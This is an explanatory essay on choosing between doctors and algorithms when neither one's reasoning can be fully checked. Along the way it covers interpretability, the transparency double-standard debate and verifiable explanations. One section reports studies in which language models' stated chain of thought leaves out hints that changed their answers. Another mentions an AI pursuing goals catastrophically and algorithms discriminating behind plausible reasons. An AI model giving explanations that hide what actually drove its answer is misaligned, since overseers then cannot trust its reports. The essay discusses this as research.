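# Choosing between a human and an algorithm when the decision process cannot be fully checked

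## What is being compared, and what does it mean that the process cannot be checked?

Hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices make decisions about people without knowing how things will turn out. A computer program can now make many of these decisions, which only a trained professional used to make. Which of the two should decide is an old question. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a simple points score with two prison psychiatrists' forecasts of who would violate parole in Illinois. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about a dozen such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reconstructs that book's argument in modern terms. Burgess gave each prisoner a 0 or a 1 on 21 factors and added them up, so anyone could redo the sum by hand. A modern program may compute with billions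 of numbers, and the professional it would replace cannot fully explain her own judgment either. The choice is therefore between two processes that nobody can follow from start to finish.

### The hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital has a drug that helps some patients and harms others, such as a blood thinner, which prevents strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. The hospital can let either its doctors or an algorithm choose who gets the drug, using the same charts. It scores each patient's result as +1 if the patient is treated and benefits, −1 if the patient is treated and harmed, and 0 if the patient is not treated.

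These numbers already reflect a value judgment. Among patients whose charts look the same, let q be the share who would benefit, and suppose the drug would harm the rest. Treating the whole group scores an average of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, per patient, so the hospital should treat whenever more than half would benefit. If it feared harm more and scored it at −3 instead of −1, the average would be 4q − 3, and it should treat only when more than three quarters would benefit. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the way the scoring, once someone has fixed it, and the rates in the data determine the best way of deciding. The hospital should therefore settle its scoring before it looks at either candidate.

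Meehl's comparison also assumed that the question had few possible answers, that both methods used the same data, and that they were judged by their average results over many cases. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. The hospital's question fits the first assumption, since the only answers are to treat or not to treat. The assumption about data is the weakest on a real ward, where a doctor can see the patient as well as the chart.

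Economists tend to count in payoffs and statisticians in losses, but the two differ only in sign, so a payoff of −1 is a loss of 1. *Risk*, in the technical sense that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, is a decision-maker's expected loss in a given state of the world. A "state" is a fact that affects the results and that the hospital may not know. Suppose that of every 100 patients, 60 would benefit from treatment and 40 would be harmed. The doctors treat 45 of the 60 and 15 of the 40, which earns 30 points, or 0.3 per patient. If the patients resemble those whose records were used to build the algorithm, the algorithm treats 50 of the 60 and 10 of the 40, and earns 0.4 per patient. If they do not, perhaps because the laboratory has changed the units of a blood test, it treats 25 of the 60 and 35 of the 40, and loses 0.1 per patient. The algorithm's risk is then −0.4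 in the familiar state (a negative risk is an expected gain) and 0.1 in the unfamiliar one. The doctors notice the new units, so their risk is −0.3 in both states.

A *decision-maker* is the person, panel or program whose output settles the case, while an adviser only recommends. The same program can move from one role to the other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets a company's chatbot renew existing prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the doctor decides and the chatbot advises. For the next 1,000, doctors review each renewal only afterwards, and from then on they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals a month. By that stage the chatbot is the decision-maker, at least in cases it does not pass on to a doctor.

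Utah has been slow to let AI prescribe without a doctor's review. About three months after the launch, every request still needed a practitioner's authorization, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In July, doctors were still reviewing all refills and the company expected to go fully automatic soon, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* In October, the state authorized an AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, again with a doctor reviewing every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

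A decision-maker can score badly because of poor capability or poor alignment. *Capability* is how well a decision-maker performs when it is trying to do the task set. *Alignment* is the match between what a decision-maker is in effect pursuing and what those who appointed it want. A tired doctor who misreads a chart falls short in capability. Another doctor may read the chart perfectly but withhold the drug because a bleed may bring a lawsuit and an untreated stroke probably won't. That doctor falls short in alignment, because he is pursuing something other than the hospital's score. An algorithm can be misaligned without having wishes. If its developers fitted it to past prescriptions, it predicts which patients doctors used to treat, and those may not be the patients who benefit. The people behind the algorithm have interests too. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as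 a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the firms and agencies that build or deploy such systems as agents who act for the public but may put their own advantage first.

### Four checks on one patient

The hospital might check four things about a decision: the steps that led to it (*process verification*), the answer itself, the decision-maker's record on earlier patients, and whether the same case gets the same decision again under the same conditions (*reproducibility*). Success on one of these checks is sometimes evidence of success on the others, but a decision can easily pass one and fail another.

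A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat is a candidate for the blood thinner, but she has a stomach ulcer that nobody has found. (The head of Utah's medical licensing board, speaking for himself, told Perrone that this sort of danger was a reason to worry about automatic renewals.) Her doctor reads the chart, applies the guideline correctly and prescribes the drug. She bleeds, and the hospital scores the decision −1, even though every step was correct. The algorithm, working from the same chart, also selects her. It has an excellent average score of 0.4 per patient over the last thousand patients, but that doesn't guarantee her a good outcome, since those patients include a hundred whom the drug harmed.

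If the algorithm is run ten times on the chart of a woman with a hidden ulcer, it may select her for the drug all ten times, making the same mistake each time. In Recht's formal treatment of Meehl's rules, any two people with identical data must get the same prediction, so a woman with a hidden ulcer and a woman without one get the same drug if their charts match.

If the patient had no ulcer, treating her would be right. An algorithm might select her because her records came from a ward whose past patients happened to do well. Its answer would be correct, but no cardiologist would accept that step in its reasoning. A doctor might prescribe the treatment on Monday, then decline on Thursday when a colleague shows him the same chart with the name removed. One of those decisions would be correct, but his decisions would not be reproducible. A doctor with a very poor record could also make the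 right decision about her.

The hospital cares most about whether the answer is right, but it cannot check this in time. The patient's outcome arrives weeks or months later, and nobody ever learns what would have happened under the other decision. In practice, people often compare the program's answer with a doctor's instead. This test is weaker than it looks, because when the two disagree, someone still has to find out which was wrong. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study by the company's own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the program's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases. Experts reviewed the mismatches and judged the program's performance superior in 36.1 percent of them.

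### Why the steps are usually out of reach

A doctor can nearly always give reasons for a prescription, but it is harder to say whether those reasons caused it. Meehl defined clinical judgment loosely, as whatever informal process goes on in a specialist's head, and Recht describes it as the decisions that clinicians cannot cleanly explain. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments using theories about what would plausibly cause them. These explanations are sometimes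 right, when the real cause was both conspicuous and plausible.

"Little or no access" may be too strong. In "choice blindness" experiments, a researcher secretly swaps the picture a participant chose for the one he rejected, and many participants then explain why they chose the picture they had in fact rejected. In the first study, participants reported only 13 percent of the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computerized versions with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not participants reported the swap, and participants had often noticed swaps that they did not mention. These were choices between photographs, with little at stake, so the results do not transfer directly to decisions on a hospital ward. Still, "limited access" seems the safer description,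 and a doctor may have doubts that he does not voice. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, even treat human judgment as another opaque algorithm, though that comparison is open to dispute.

Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, pose almost the opposite problem, because every step can be inspected but few of the steps have a known meaning. A network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Nobody labels any of the weights "ulcer" or "kidney function". Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained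 in 2023 that researchers understood the arithmetic but not why it results in the behavior they observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes researchers as often unable to trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

Researchers can recover some of the missing labels by experiment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons give as compact a description of its computation as the special tools researchers had built to replace them. The team then used the neurons to trace which parts of the model affect an output. Researchers can use a partial map like this to find a bad step, but not to rule out others.

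In the Utah agreement, Doctronic promises to log every decision point, "ensuring full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". A log can show that the chatbot asked about new symptoms, what the patient replied, and that a renewal followed. But if a neural network produced the renewal from that reply, the log doesn't explain why, so the reasoning is not fully traceable.

People call all of this a "black box", but the term covers obstacles with different remedies. Secrecy is the easiest to remedy. The vendor of the hospital's algorithm may refuse to show how it works, or the doctor may keep the lawsuit out of her notes, but somebody has the information, and a contract or a court can require them to disclose it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the usual excuses for secrecy, trade secrets and the fear that people will game a system they understand, can both be covers for self-interest.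 They would first require disclosure of the pattern of a system's errors, which the owner can share without revealing the design, and require more if the pattern looks suspicious.

A decision process can be too long to check even when its owner hides nothing. A doctor could read any branch of a decision tree with a hundred thousand branches, but no doctor will read them all. Spending one second on each of a billion weights would take almost 32 years. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people competent to understand a system in principle may be unable to go through it in practice. Checking a sample of the steps helps somewhat, as does using a second program to search the steps for a specified fault.

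If nobody knows how to interpret a system's steps, disclosing them or spending more time on them doesn't help. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), the usual starting point for this discussion, distinguishes secrecy, a reader's lack of technical skill, and opacity that comes from learning algorithms and their scale. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on machine learning in medicine, calls this last kind "cognitive mismatch" because the system's reasoning doesn't fit the way people understand things. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, as reported in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), separates systems that an expert could explain to a judge from those that are opaque by nature. These categories don't match exactly, and Burrell's third covers both a system's size and the lack of meaning in its steps. It is more useful for the hospital to ask whether the obstacle could be removed by a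 lawyer, by more time, or only by a discovery that nobody has made yet.

If the answer is the discovery, the hospital has to choose without the steps. It can ask how well each decision-maker does on average over the patients it will actually see, but it also has to ask how badly each could do. In the figures above, the algorithm beats the doctors by 0.1 per patient in the familiar state and trails them by 0.4 in the unfamiliar one. Decision theorists disagree about how much the worse state should count when nobody knows which one holds. The hospital also has to decide whether anything besides results matters. Recht thinks it does, because doctors and judges often consider benefits that no actuarial score records, and because the effect on the person concerned matters more to her than the effect on the average. The woman with the irregular heartbeat may want someone who can answer for the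 decision, which the hospital's scoring doesn't count.

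## Is a person's reasoning any easier to check than an algorithm's?

A hospital that has to choose without seeing the steps may still feel that its doctors have an advantage, because somebody can ask a doctor why. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this advantage is largely imaginary. They suspect that critics of opaque AI want a kind of openness that judges and doctors have never provided. Their double-standard argument runs roughly as follows:

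1. Human decision-makers are opaque. The reasons they give often differ from what moved them.
2. Hospitals and courts let them decide anyway, on the strength of those reasons.
3. Developers can make algorithms at least as transparent as that.
4. What is transparent enough for a person is transparent enough for an algorithm making the same decision.
5. So opacity is no special reason to reject an algorithm.

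One of the reports that Zerilli and colleagues criticize was published in 2018 by a committee of the UK House of Lords. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, and it was willing to give up some accuracy for this. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a judge explains a sentence in terms of her beliefs and goals, and nobody asks her to explain what happened in her neurons. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for this way of explaining behavior, the "intentional stance", as opposed to the "design stance", which explains how the parts of a system work together. They argue that an algorithm's explanations should be of the same kind as the judge's.

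The hospital could explain its algorithm's decision by listing how much each item on the chart counted for or against treatment, or by stating what would have had to be different for the patient to get the drug. It could also describe a similar past patient, or give the share of patients her age whom the algorithm selects. Developers can produce such explanations by querying the program, without interpreting its weights.

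Zerilli and colleagues would probably accept stricter rules for algorithms in a field where machines could become far more accurate and less biased than people. But they don't accept that an algorithm needs stricter rules because its decisions affect millions of people. A supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, so if higher stakes require more transparency, the court must provide it too.

### How well people know the causes of their choices

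The claim that human decision-makers are opaque rests heavily on Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. No one mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. Position also affected choices when 378 people judged four different nightgowns.

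In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. Even this was not good evidence of insight, because for some pairs nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

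A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier is closer to professional problem-solving. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint. Some had also seen a second hint, which Maier knew to be useless, and all of them said it had helped.

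These results may not fully apply to doctors. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. The stockings were also identical, so shoppers had no good reason for their choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because the hospital wants to know the causes.

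A more serious challenge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Across five studies, people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer the process from the choices, then compared it with the reports. People often knew how they had chosen, and described it more accurately than informed observers did. Weighing a patient's age against her kidney function seems closer to this than to picking stockings, but a doctor also has to forecast what a drug will do, while the participants were following their own preferences. Doctors therefore seem partly opaque, and their reports are probably least accurate about influences they would never think of, such as a chart's position in the pile.

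Courts' procedures for catching bad reasoning leave gaps. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review that concluded prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, so an important part of the judge's reasoning gets little scrutiny.

### Why the expert seems easier to understand

People worry more about algorithms than about doctors and judges, even though the reasoning of doctors and judges is also hard to see. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that this is because people only think they understand how humans decide. Its three experiments each had about 400 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants considered either a human or an algorithm judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, assessing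 job applicants from video interviews, or diagnosing disease from MRI scans. Half rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The other half had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
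| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the decision process lowered people's confidence that they understood it, and the drop was larger for humans than for algorithms. The judge's lead over the algorithm in rated understanding shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, and the radiologist's from 1.52 to 0.33. The recruiter kept a lead of 0.80. Individual ratings varied widely, and this difference between humans and algorithms accounted for only 2 to 3 percent of the variation not explained by the rest of the design.

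Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine themselves in the expert's place. To test this, they told some of 400 participants that judging a defendant's risk is easy for ordinary people, and told others that it is very difficult. Explaining the judge's process lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding by 1.38 points if they had heard the task was easy, and by 0.48 if they had heard it was difficult. What they heard made no significant difference to their ratings for the algorithm. In another experiment, participants who first thought about how they differed from a radiologist lost most of their illusion of understanding radiologists.

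Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same illusion about medical decisions in a set of preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, and linked it to patients' reluctance to use medical AI. These findings give the hospital reason to distrust the feeling that a doctor's reasoning is easy to see, but they don't show that it can't be understood. The participants in Bonezzi and colleagues' studies were members of the public rating their own understanding, and a cardiologist might well follow another cardiologist's thinking better than they could. A person can also predict a judge's decisions quite well without being able to describe how she thinks.

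People can have a similar illusion about algorithms. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people feel they understand an algorithm better when they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. A vendor could therefore make its program seem more transparent by adding a button marked "Why?".

### Do language models report what drives their answers?

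Language models can give reasons too, and many now write out a "chain of thought" before answering. Researchers test these reasons much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers. They change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasoning mentions the change. In 2025, Anthropic did this by adding hints to the answer for two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that for some types of hint, the stated reasoning was faithful as little as 25 percent of the time. Reasoning models may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three of them substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the study used only one kind of hint, which played on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

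Planted hints have the same weakness as identical stockings, since the experimenter chooses cases in which the report is likely to fail. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its next answer. They gave 18 models short descriptions, including patients who might have heart disease, and collected a yes-or-no answer and an explanation for each. Other models then had to predict what the first model would answer about a similar case, which differed in at most two features for the medical questions. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

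gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations were informative but left most of the observers' errors uncorrected. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This resembles Morris and colleagues' finding that people describe their own choices better than observers do.

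In about 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction, and the smallest models had the highest rates. One question described a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues used prepared questions, while Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for strange behavior in ordinary conversations and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of computer code with two inputs named "max" and "min", and got the range of the code's output wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which did not change what the code did,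 the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The misleading names had influenced the answer, much as "ocean" and "moon" had influenced the students.

The researchers also tested whether looking inside the network helps. A stronger model read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behavior. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that turn a network's internal activity into words or labeled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both what was edited and the behavior, but rarely included a claim that one caused the other. For one tool, such a claim appeared for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had changed the behavior. The main tests covered two target models of modest size, and the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier work on models with deliberately implanted quirks, so better tools may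 help.

The hospital can check its algorithm's reasons by changing one line of a chart and running the program thirty more times, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This is one clear advantage over checking a doctor's reasons, because a doctor would remember the patient.

### Should algorithms meet a higher standard?

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with two arguments. The first begins with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A program that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the program pushed the nose down. It is true that the program "believed" the plane was climbing, but this description leaves out what engineers most need to know, that the design allowed a single faulty sensor to bring down the plane. People can redesign a program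 far more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people are therefore more responsible for what programs do and should by default hold programs to a higher standard.

If this is right, the hospital should insist on seeing how its algorithm is built, and should employ someone who can understand the design. But the argument is weaker against neural networks in particular. Relying on one sensor is an ordinary engineering flaw, which an investigator can find without interpreting any learned weights. Someone could likewise find the fault with the blood test whose units changed by comparing the laboratory's units with those the program expected. Hospitals also look for design faults behind human errors, such as two drugs in similar bottles. And Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that their default may not hold where it would rule out a powerful but opaque algorithm. Their argument is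 a reason for the hospital to ask more of the algorithm's makers, but not a reason to choose the doctors.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue against the claim that developers can always make an algorithm as transparent as a person. On Dennett's account, it only makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system if doing so reliably predicts its behavior. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures using 1,200 inputs that represent pixel colors. One of its decisive features might be x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³. No belief about dogs corresponds to that formula. Even if the answer would have changed had pixel x₂ been blue, knowing this won't reliably predict the answer for the next picture. A second program could give a simpler explanation in plain words, but nobody could check that explanation against a feature that nobody understands.

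This is a gap in the double-standard argument, though probably a narrower one for the hospital than for the dog detector, because age and kidney function, unlike a single pixel, mean something to a doctor. Researchers can also measure whether explanations predict behavior, and Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations do so to a limited extent. Human reasons sometimes fail the same test. A shopper's remarks about the quality of the stockings, for example, would be a poor guide to which pair she'd choose if someone rearranged them. For systems that no such explanation fits, Günther and Kasirzadeh fall back on describing the design, but knowing how many layers the network has doesn't tell a patient why she was refused the drug. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that openness about inner workings is the wrong way to make decisions fair or let people contest them, and that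 showing why a decision is correct would work better.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if algorithms are as transparent as people, it doesn't follow that the same amount of transparency is enough for both, because what happens in the hidden part also matters. Human minds evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and their hidden workings are fairly stable, uniform and safe. AI systems develop quickly, from different data and for different purposes. In the extreme case, which Hill takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI pursues its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. A more everyday worry is that an algorithm might discriminate in a new way that nobody knows to look for, which would be even harder to notice if it also gave plausible reasons for its decisions. Hill denies that this is a double standard, because if new kinds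 of people appeared whose minds were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

This is the most convincing of the replies, and the hospital's figures illustrate it. The doctors notice when the units change and the algorithm doesn't, even if both can give equally good reasons for their prescriptions. But Hill compares humans in general with AI in general, while the hospital is comparing its doctors with one program. If the developer doesn't update that program, it may be more stable than a doctor at the end of a night shift. Uniformity among doctors also has a drawback, since no colleague will correct a prejudice they all share. Most importantly, Hill's argument shows that the hospital needs some assurance about the hidden part, and transparency is only one way to get it. The hospital could also test the program under unusual conditions or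 limit what it may decide. These approaches may work better for now, since the tools for looking inside helped so little in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the claim that people and algorithms are equally opaque. When a person gives a reason, Peters argues, she also commits to acting on it, and other people will criticize her if she doesn't. So a reason that was false when she gave it can become true of her later decisions.

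Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of faces again, those who had defended a face they hadn't chosen now chose it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and a week later their attitudes were still shifted towards it, especially if they had given reasons for it.

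Peters argues that people can come to act on the reasons they give, but that algorithms with a separate explanation program can't. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a second program explains the predictions by age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The second program has no effect on the first, so the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A judge who wrongly cited age might begin to rely on it. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent in this way. He grants that they don't always live up to their reasons, and in 2022 he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict decisions.

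If Peters is right, a doctor who explains a decision partly commits herself to deciding the same way in future. If she says she withheld a blood thinner because of the patient's kidneys, she will tend to treat the next such patient the same way, particularly if her colleagues heard her say it. This can make her easier to predict without making her decisions any better. In the experiments, people stuck to reasons that the experimenters had tricked them into giving. If the doctor's real motive was fear of a lawsuit, following her invented rule about kidneys may deprive other patients of a drug that would help them.

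Because people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, Peters also infers that they mostly keep to their stated reasons. But only someone who sees both decisions can notice that they conflict. If a doctor prescribes a drug on Monday and declines to on Thursday for essentially the same chart, there may be no one who has seen both decisions.

The contrast with machines has weakened since 2022. Peters had in mind one program that decides and another that explains, but a language model does both, and developers can train it so that its explanations match its decisions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would have changed their own answer. The models improved considerably, including on kinds of conversation absent from their training. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words had mixed results. This training changes the model's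 report to fit its behavior, whereas Peters's doctor changes her behavior to fit her report. Either could help a hospital that wants to know how the next patient will fare.

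## What can be verified without following the reasoning?

Some answers are so much easier to check than to find that it hardly matters who found them or how. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the Lean community blog, confirmed that the proof was correct.

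### Proofs that a program can check

This was possible because the proof was in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The test does not depend on why a step is clever, or on whether Alpöge or Claude thought of it. One independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

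Understanding the proof took people longer than checking it took machines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all four of his machine checks had finished without errors by November 21. A day later, his guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

People still had to check that the code stated the right theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, shows how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but leaves out the word "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had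 code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

The checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Lean's developers then encouraged more independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner built one with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Mathematicians still have to trust one short statement and a few small programs, but no longer 17 million lines.

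The hospital can't get a proof like this for "this patient will benefit", because that conclusion doesn't follow from the chart. Whether the 70-year-old woman bleeds depends on an ulcer that nobody has recorded, and partly on luck, so the hospital still has to worry about who decides. Some parts of the decision are easy to check. A nurse can recalculate a dose from the patient's weight, or look through her medicines for one that conflicts with the blood thinner. These checks work equally well on a doctor's prescription and a program's, and they can show that a prescription is wrong but not that it will help.

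### Explanations that let someone check the answer

When a doctor or a program explains an answer, the stated reason may not be the real one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, this matters much less than whether the explanation helps the decision-maker verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI adviser says that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI blindly or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works however the AI found the path. Computer scientists call this sort of solution a "certificate". It may take a very long time to find but only a short time to check.

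Even in a maze, a drawn path doesn't let a person check every answer. If the path crosses a wall, she knows that it is wrong, but another path may still work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld expect that she would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

An adviser whose answers are easy to check can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who labels images correctly 80 percent of the time, working with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself. Together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the time. The pair does better than either could alone, which is called "complementary performance". If she couldn't check the answers, she would do best to ignore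 the AI.

To test the idea, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 study-task combinations in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow people to verify the answer. Most of these explanations showed how much each feature had counted, and one of the tasks was choosing treatment for sepsis. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of the 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In the other five combinations, which involved solving mazes and answering factual or reading questions, the explanation did allow verification, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five.

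This split may be too clean, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the studies' results were already public. The five successes also all come from tasks that have a definite answer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task. This may not matter much for the hospital, since its own task has no definite answer.

The blood thinner example shows why a list of influential features helps so little. For the woman with the hidden ulcer, the algorithm might list her age, her irregular heartbeat and her healthy kidneys. These are all good reasons to treat her, so a doctor who reads the list will probably agree with the algorithm, and she will bleed. Fok and Weld call this "plausible but wrong". A bad explanation also sometimes leads a doctor to reject a right answer.

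An explanation that allows checking helps only if people check. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments in Fok and Weld's review, think people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of being wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that in their five studies, explanations reduced blind trust when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when good performance paid better. A doctor with four minutes per patient has little reason to check a long explanation, even when checking is possible.

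*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) finds that supporting tools can help people check an AI's answers against a document. But explanations written by a language model also made people rely on the AI more than they did with the document alone, and in one condition people were worse at detecting its errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) introduces a score for how well a justification helps people separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and finds that improving the score requires outside information suited to the field.

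The hospital should ask both its algorithm and its doctors for facts that somebody can look up, such as the date of a kidney test or the trial that included patients like this one. A colleague can then confirm the facts behind the decision, though the conclusion that the patient will benefit is still a forecast.

### Was the announced rule the one applied?

A patient who doesn't get the drug may simply want to know whether the hospital treated her like everyone else. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "procedural regularity" for decisions made under an announced set of rules applied consistently in every case. Publishing the program's source code doesn't establish procedural regularity. With machine learning, the code shows how the program learned but not the rule it ended up with. Even if the vendor publishes the rule, the patient can't tell whether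 the hospital used it in her case.

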